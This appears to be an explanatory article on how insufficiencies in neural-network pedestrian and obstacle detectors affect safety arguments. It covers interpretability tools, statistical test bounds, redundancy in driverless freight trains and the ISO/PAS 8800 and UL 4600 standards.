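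The labels are also uncertain. To check them, the researchers generated pictures for every available label and measured how strongly each component responded to the pictures for its own label. A score of 1 means that no other label's pictures activated the component more, and 0 means that none activated it less. For the last layer of ResNet50v2, the average score was 0.75 with ImageNet's class names, against 0.06 for random labels. With a broader vocabulary of parts, colours and textures, it was 0.45, against 0.09. For the network's first block, SemanticLens's labels and random labels both scored around 0.5, so a text search is most informative near the output.

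Every label depends on what the second model can recognise. If CLIP cannot distinguish a wheelchair from a pushchair, an auditor who searches for one will find components for the other. If CLIP has learned the same association between palm trees and oxen as the classifier, its label may hide the fault. Some features have no suitable description. The traces by which CNNs recognised a hospital were spread over most of the X-ray, and crops showing them would probably look like ordinary parts of a chest. As with activation maps, an auditor can find the component that responds to a feature only if the image collection contains that feature.

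The whole network still needs to be tested after relevance scores are computed. The scores come from the same family of methods as LRP heatmaps, and some methods in that family outline an object even when the network's weights are random. Similarly, if a concept model can detect "arm" from a layer, the layer contains that information, but the detector may not use it. The skin-cancer audit shows why the test should use altered images as well as disabled components.

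### Transfer to vision transformers

SemanticLens also works on vision transformers, but the descriptions are less clear. Dreyer and colleagues found that ResNet components had a more recognisable common theme than transformer components. They attribute this partly to ReLU, which removes negative values and so ties a high activation more closely to one pattern. Many transformers do not use ReLU, and their components can mix several signals. The cropping method was also not available for transformers, so the researchers used a coarser map of where each component was active.

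One possible remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents a layer's activations using components, only a few of which are active at a time. SemanticLens could then describe these components instead. Another remedy is to penalise activity during training. This raised the clarity score of one CNN, ResNet34, from 45% to 60%, but the developer of a safety-related system would also have to check how much it reduces accuracy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into the computations inside neural networks, cautions that many problems must be solved before the field can deliver many of its practical benefits.

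The concept models of Schwalbe and colleagues should be easier to transfer to vision transformers, because they need only a list of activations for each position in the image, and a vision transformer has one for each patch. Their study, however, covered only Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, which both compute their features with CNNs. Some detectors pass a CNN's feature maps to a transformer for further processing, so an audit of the CNN alone could miss a weakness that arises in the transformer. Carmakers rarely publish the designs of their perception networks, so it is hard to say how many vehicles still rely mainly on CNNs.

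## What a discovered insufficiency adds to a safety argument

Suppose one of these searches reveals that a team's pedestrian detector often misses people in wheelchairs. The team can now try to repair the detector. The discovery also casts doubt on the earlier tests, which had convinced the team that the detector was good enough. How serious that doubt is depends on what the tests were supposed to establish. Burton and colleagues set this out formally in the 2019 paper that also contains the masking experiment.

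### A contract for the network

The most ambitious claim would be that the network $M$ gives the specified answer $S(i)$ for every possible image $i$. Since nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, Burton and colleagues use a contract instead. It consists of assumptions $A$ about the circumstances of use and guarantees $G$ about the output:

$$\text{for every } i \text{ that meets } A:\quad G(i, M(i))$$

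The assumption might be that at least half of every pedestrian is visible, and the guarantee might be that the detector draws a box within ten pixels of the correct position. The contract's guarantee then doesn't cover a pedestrian who is 90% hidden. A separate argument about the whole vehicle has to show that the assumption is realistic and the guarantee is enough to prevent accidents.

The negation of the contract gives testers something to search for, namely an image that meets the assumptions and violates the guarantees:

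$$\text{there is an } i \text{ that meets } A:\quad \text{not } G(i, M(i))$$

The first half of this condition rules out many apparent failures. If a generator alters a house number until people can no longer read it, the picture does not satisfy any sensible assumption, so a wrong answer does not violate the contract.

A single image of this kind refutes the contract, and any realistic detector has some such images. Burton and colleagues therefore weaken the claim and require only that the guarantees hold with a high enough probability. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) add that this probability depends on how often each input occurs in use. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 2% at dusk, and 5% of encounters happen at dusk. Its miss rate on the road is 0.195%. The same detector would miss 0.1% of pedestrians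 in a test set of only daylight images and 1.05% in one split evenly between daylight and dusk.

Nobody can run the network on every image it will ever meet. Developers instead take a sample $s$, compute some measure $E$ on it, such as the share of tests passed, and compare the result with a target $t$. If $c$ is the performance that the contract requires, the argument is

$$E(s) > t \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(G(i, M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) > c$$

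Several kinds of evidence can go on the left, each with its own target. The left side is a measurement that anyone can repeat, but the arrow has to be justified by a separate argument.

### Four claims behind the arrow

Burton and colleagues divide that argument into four claims. The sample must be able to reveal the faults that matter. The measure must be relevant, meaning that reaching the target correlates with good performance under the contract. The sample must be representative of the conditions of use. Finally, it must be possible to extrapolate the result to the whole input domain, even if some causes of failure are unknown.

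They apply these claims to an ordinary test dataset and to a published method of robustness analysis. This method is used to prove that no change within a region of small changes around a chosen image alters the network's answer.

| Claim | Test dataset | Robustness analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals faults | Gives an overall score but can hide systematic weaknesses, and is poor at finding robustness problems | Finds only faults due to the kinds of disturbance that the tester defined |
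| Relevant measure | A failure points directly to a weakness on realistic images, if the camera and surroundings match those in use | The connection to performance under the contract is unclear |
| Representative sample | Probably shares the biases of the training data, and may lack rare but critical cases | Covers each region completely, but only around the chosen images |
| Extrapolation | Limited by the dataset's size and distribution | No clear method |

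The two methods have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. But neither supports the last claim well, and Burton and colleagues conclude that existing methods provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case.

The missed wheelchair users undermine the first claim for the old test set, because the set did not reveal a fault that matters. They also undermine the third claim if the set contained no wheelchairs. The measured score may still be accurate for the images in the set, but the team can no longer rely on what it inferred from that score. Burton and colleagues similarly use their masking experiment as evidence that test data may not reveal faults. They did not report any additional missed pedestrians, so the experiment gives only a reason for doubt. The higher miss rate for children is much stronger evidence of the same kind.

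### From a finding to a requirement

Burton and Herd describe a cycle in which developers collect data, train and evaluate a model, and analyse the causes and consequences of errors before starting again. For the wheelchair users, the cycle might go as follows.

The team first records the triggering condition as narrowly as the evidence allows. For example, "wheelchairs" may be too broad if the detector misses only wheelchair users seen from the side, or too narrow if it also misses people on mobility scooters. The team must also find out whether another sensor, such as radar, would stop the car when the detector misses someone.

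The next step is to set a numerical requirement, for instance that the detector must miss at most 1% of wheelchair users under stated conditions. This requirement needs its own test images, which must not be used for training. To support the 1% limit with 95% confidence, the detector would have to find every wheelchair user in 299 independent and representative cases, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Collecting that many cases may be difficult for a team that had no wheelchair users in its data a month earlier.

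The team can then retrain the network or restrict the use of the detector. A restriction changes $A$ instead of $M$, and it can always make the contract true by excluding every image that the network gets wrong. It is legitimate only if someone can keep the assumption true in operation. For example, an operator can exclude snow by keeping driverless shuttles in the depot when it snows, but has no way to keep wheelchair users off a public street.

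As a third option, the developers could simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not. Burton and Herd list this among their measures for pedestrian recognition. It would then matter less whether anyone had thought of wheelchairs. The drawback is that a vehicle may need to know that an obstacle is a person to predict its movements.

If retraining does not achieve the required performance, the developers have to renegotiate the requirement and tell whoever builds the vehicle about the remaining weakness, so that another component can compensate for it.

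The last step is to check the repair. Burton and Herd call for "monotonic safety improvements", meaning that a change which improves one property must not unacceptably degrade another. Totals can hide such damage. Suppose the old network missed 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 45. It could have found 20 people the old one missed but missed 15 the old one found. The team should therefore compare the results person by person and analyse the 15 new misses as it did the original finding. It should also repeat the searches that examine correct answers, because retraining on new wheelchair pictures could teach the network a new spurious feature, such as a hospital entrance if most of the pictures were taken there.

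In Burton and Herd's model argument, visual tools such as ScrutinAI support the claim that developers took suitable measures to reduce weaknesses during development. But the claim that the finished network performs well enough requires tests and, where feasible, formal proofs.

### How many insufficiencies remain

After a repair, the detector may still have other weaknesses. A test can put an upper bound on how often they cause failures, provided that its images resemble those the detector processes in use, but no test can establish how many weaknesses remain.

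If a detector fails on a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is about 0.0497, so a detector with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. A team that observes no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For larger tests, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

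The limit applies to the average failure rate over all cases, so a detector can meet it and still have serious weaknesses. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses every wheelchair user, the failure rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A random sample of 3,000 pedestrians has a 22% chance of including no wheelchair users, so the detector could easily pass.

The conditions are also hard to meet:

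- *Independence.* At 30 frames per second, 3,000 video frames last 100 seconds. If they all show the same street, they are closer to one test than to 3,000.
- *Representativeness.* Burton and Herd point out that nobody knows the true distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.
- *A correct test oracle.* If annotators overlook the same camouflaged pedestrian as the detector, the test counts a miss as a success.
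- *An unchanged network.* Retraining produces a different $M$, and the 3,000 passes belong to the old one. Reusing the same images is weak evidence if the developers used the earlier failures on them to guide the repair.

The second condition conflicts with most methods for finding insufficiencies. A tester who looks for weaknesses selects difficult or unusual images, so the failure rate on those images is a poor estimate of the rate on the road. A team therefore needs one set of images for finding weaknesses and another, drawn as randomly as possible from actual use, for estimating how often those weaknesses cause failures.

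A team can also use failures from the random set to estimate roughly how much is still undiscovered. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If a team sorts 200 failures by cause and 12 of them have a cause that no other failure shares, about 6% of future failures will probably have a cause that the team has not seen. The estimate depends on how well the failures are sorted. A clustering method that discards isolated images as noise, as DBSCAN does, would remove the 12 failures on which the estimate is based.

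### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to make such an estimate strong enough for certification. Their example is an unstaffed freight train that runs on ordinary open track and must recognise obstacles with its cameras.

Peleska and colleagues analyse the network's layers mathematically and divide the possible input images into classes. They use these classes in a statistical test that estimates the probability of a remaining classification error and an upper confidence limit for it. They argue that testers must take the network's internal structure into account to justify the claim that the tests covered the whole trained network. This use of the internal structure is more demanding than neuron coverage because it produces an error probability.

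Dividing images into classes helps testers deal with groups of errors that no test has found, because they can calculate how many classes they have probably not reached. If a class makes up a share $q$ of the images, the probability that none of $n$ random images belongs to it is $(1-q)^n$. With 1,000 equally common classes, a number invented for illustration, 3,000 random images would leave about 50 classes untested. After 10,000 images, there is a 96% chance that every class has been tested. Real classes would differ greatly in frequency, and the rarest would determine how long the test takes.

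Such a calculation also relies on the assumption that one correct answer in a class is a good sign for the rest of the class. If the classes are based on the network's own processing, they can group together pictures that the network wrongly processes in similar ways. For example, a network might process a person in dark clothing between the rails in much the same way as an empty track in shadow, so both pictures might belong to the same class. A correct "no obstacle" for the empty track would then make the class look safe, although the same answer for the picture of the person could kill someone.

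The error probability of one network is also only part of the calculation. The target is less than one hazardous failure in $10^7$ hours. To support this rate with 95% confidence by failure-free operation alone, a train would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Peleska and colleagues instead combine three modules, each with two channels. The train proceeds only if all three agree; otherwise it enters a safe state. They calculate that this design can meet the target with cameras alone at speeds up to 120 km/h, and conclude that it is already certifiable.

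The calculation depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose each module overlooks an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If the modules fail independently, all three overlook the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If just 1% of one module's failures have a cause that also affects the other two, all three do so about once in 100,000 cases, which is ten thousand times as often. Such causes include fog and a gap in training images that all the modules share. An unknown insufficiency is therefore most dangerous when it affects every channel, and testing each channel separately would not show whether it does. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other types of sensor, which would help more than another camera.

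They do not extend their conclusion to driverless high-speed passenger trains. They consider a trustworthy safety argument for these trains infeasible because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection above 120 km/h. They also use machine learning only for perception, so that most of the train's control system can be certified conventionally.

### What the standards ask for

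The terms "insufficiency" and "triggering condition" come from ISO 21448. A newer document, *ISO/PAS 8800:2024 Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, listed in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), builds on that standard. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

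In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compare ISO/PAS 8800 with eight other standards, reports and laws, and consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. By their account, it names properties that a model should have, including robustness, the ability to generalise, predictability and fairness, and it recommends robustness testing, more varied training data and redundant components. It is less clear from their comparison whether the document covers explainability, because they write that it directly addresses a lack of explainability but do not mark it as covering that limitation in their overview table.

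According to the same table, ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers all five limitations that Sämann and colleagues listed in 2020. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe one set of tests. Under UL 4600, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises it, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. Heatmaps that mark pedestrians' bodies could easily meet the first condition but, as the experiments with planted faults suggest, still fail the second.

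Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the existing documents do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks. In their risk analysis, a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, but it can hide failures because developers cannot validate or debug the model.

### Whether the argument can succeed

Burton and Herd describe "significant debate" about whether any amount of such evidence can justify relying on a learned detector in traffic. Their own answer depends on how well people understand two things.

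| Environment and task | Behaviour of the network | Convincing safety argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly understood | Well understood | Possible eventually, with continuous evaluation |
| Well understood | Poorly understood | Possible |
| Poorly understood | Poorly understood | "Not conceivable" with current methods |

A large CNN that detects pedestrians on any city street seems to belong in the last row. Their reason is clearer if we apply the levels of uncertainty they borrow from the economist Sheila Dow to the test with 3,000 cases. The lower levels include chance variation between samples, which the 0.1% limit accounts for. A higher level concerns whether the evidence is complete, for instance whether the cases include dusk and rain. At the highest level they use, people do not know enough about the situation to say what complete evidence would be. A team that has never considered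 wheelchairs is at that level, and it could lower the 0.1% limit by testing a larger sample and still not know what it had failed to consider.

Burton and Herd propose making the problem smaller: developers would start in a restricted environment, collect observations there, and relax the restrictions as their understanding grows. If an unexpected triggering condition appears, they would tighten the restrictions or withdraw the system until they had a new argument. Better visualisation could in principle also help, by moving a network from the last row of the table to the first. The failures of heatmaps on planted faults suggest that, so far, visualisation moves a network only a small part of the way.

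Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), attempts this by changing the network. The detector learns to represent heads, torsos, arms and legs as separate clusters of activations, and bases its detections on how similar an image region is to these clusters. A reviewer can then check the clusters directly, without searching a finished network for concepts.

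He measured how well the clusters held up when he changed the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the strictest version of the score fell by 0.11 for hue and by at most 0.02 for the others. Because these results are about clusters, a developer who wanted to use them in a safety case would have to show that well-separated clusters are associated with fewer missed pedestrians, which is the claim about relevance that Burton and colleagues formulated in 2019.

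Feifel's detection results give some support for this, but they also show that other factors matter a lot. The figures below give his version of the log-average miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground of real street photographs.

| Detector | Training images | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Synthetic, with labels | 19.79% |
| With body-part clusters | Synthetic, with labels | 17.44% |
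| With body-part clusters | Synthetic with labels, real without | 8.26% |
| Ordinary | Real, with labels | 3.03% |

With the same synthetic training images, the clusters lowered the miss rate by 2.35 percentage points. Real images made a far larger difference, and the ordinary detector with labelled real images did best. A safety engineer choosing between the last two rows would have to weigh a network that is easier to inspect against one that misses fewer people.

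Feifel's safety argument, which he calls initial, addresses clearly visible pedestrians, interpretability and the step from synthetic to real images. It lists other detection errors, robustness and the network's uncertainty as open items. He also states that no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving exists yet. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, similarly see gaps between what developers can show for autonomous systems with AI and for conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extensions to existing methods that "may go some way" to reducing these gaps.

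Peleska and colleagues are more confident than Burton and Herd, but their positions are similar. Peleska and colleagues limit the speed, confine machine learning to one component and rely on redundancy, much as Burton and Herd recommend for a problem that is otherwise too complex. They still disagree about whether developers can show that redundant channels fail independently and that test images represent an open environment. If a newly discovered insufficiency affects all channels at once, or if the test data contain nothing like its triggering condition, the calculated failure rate is no longer justified, however many tests the system has passed.
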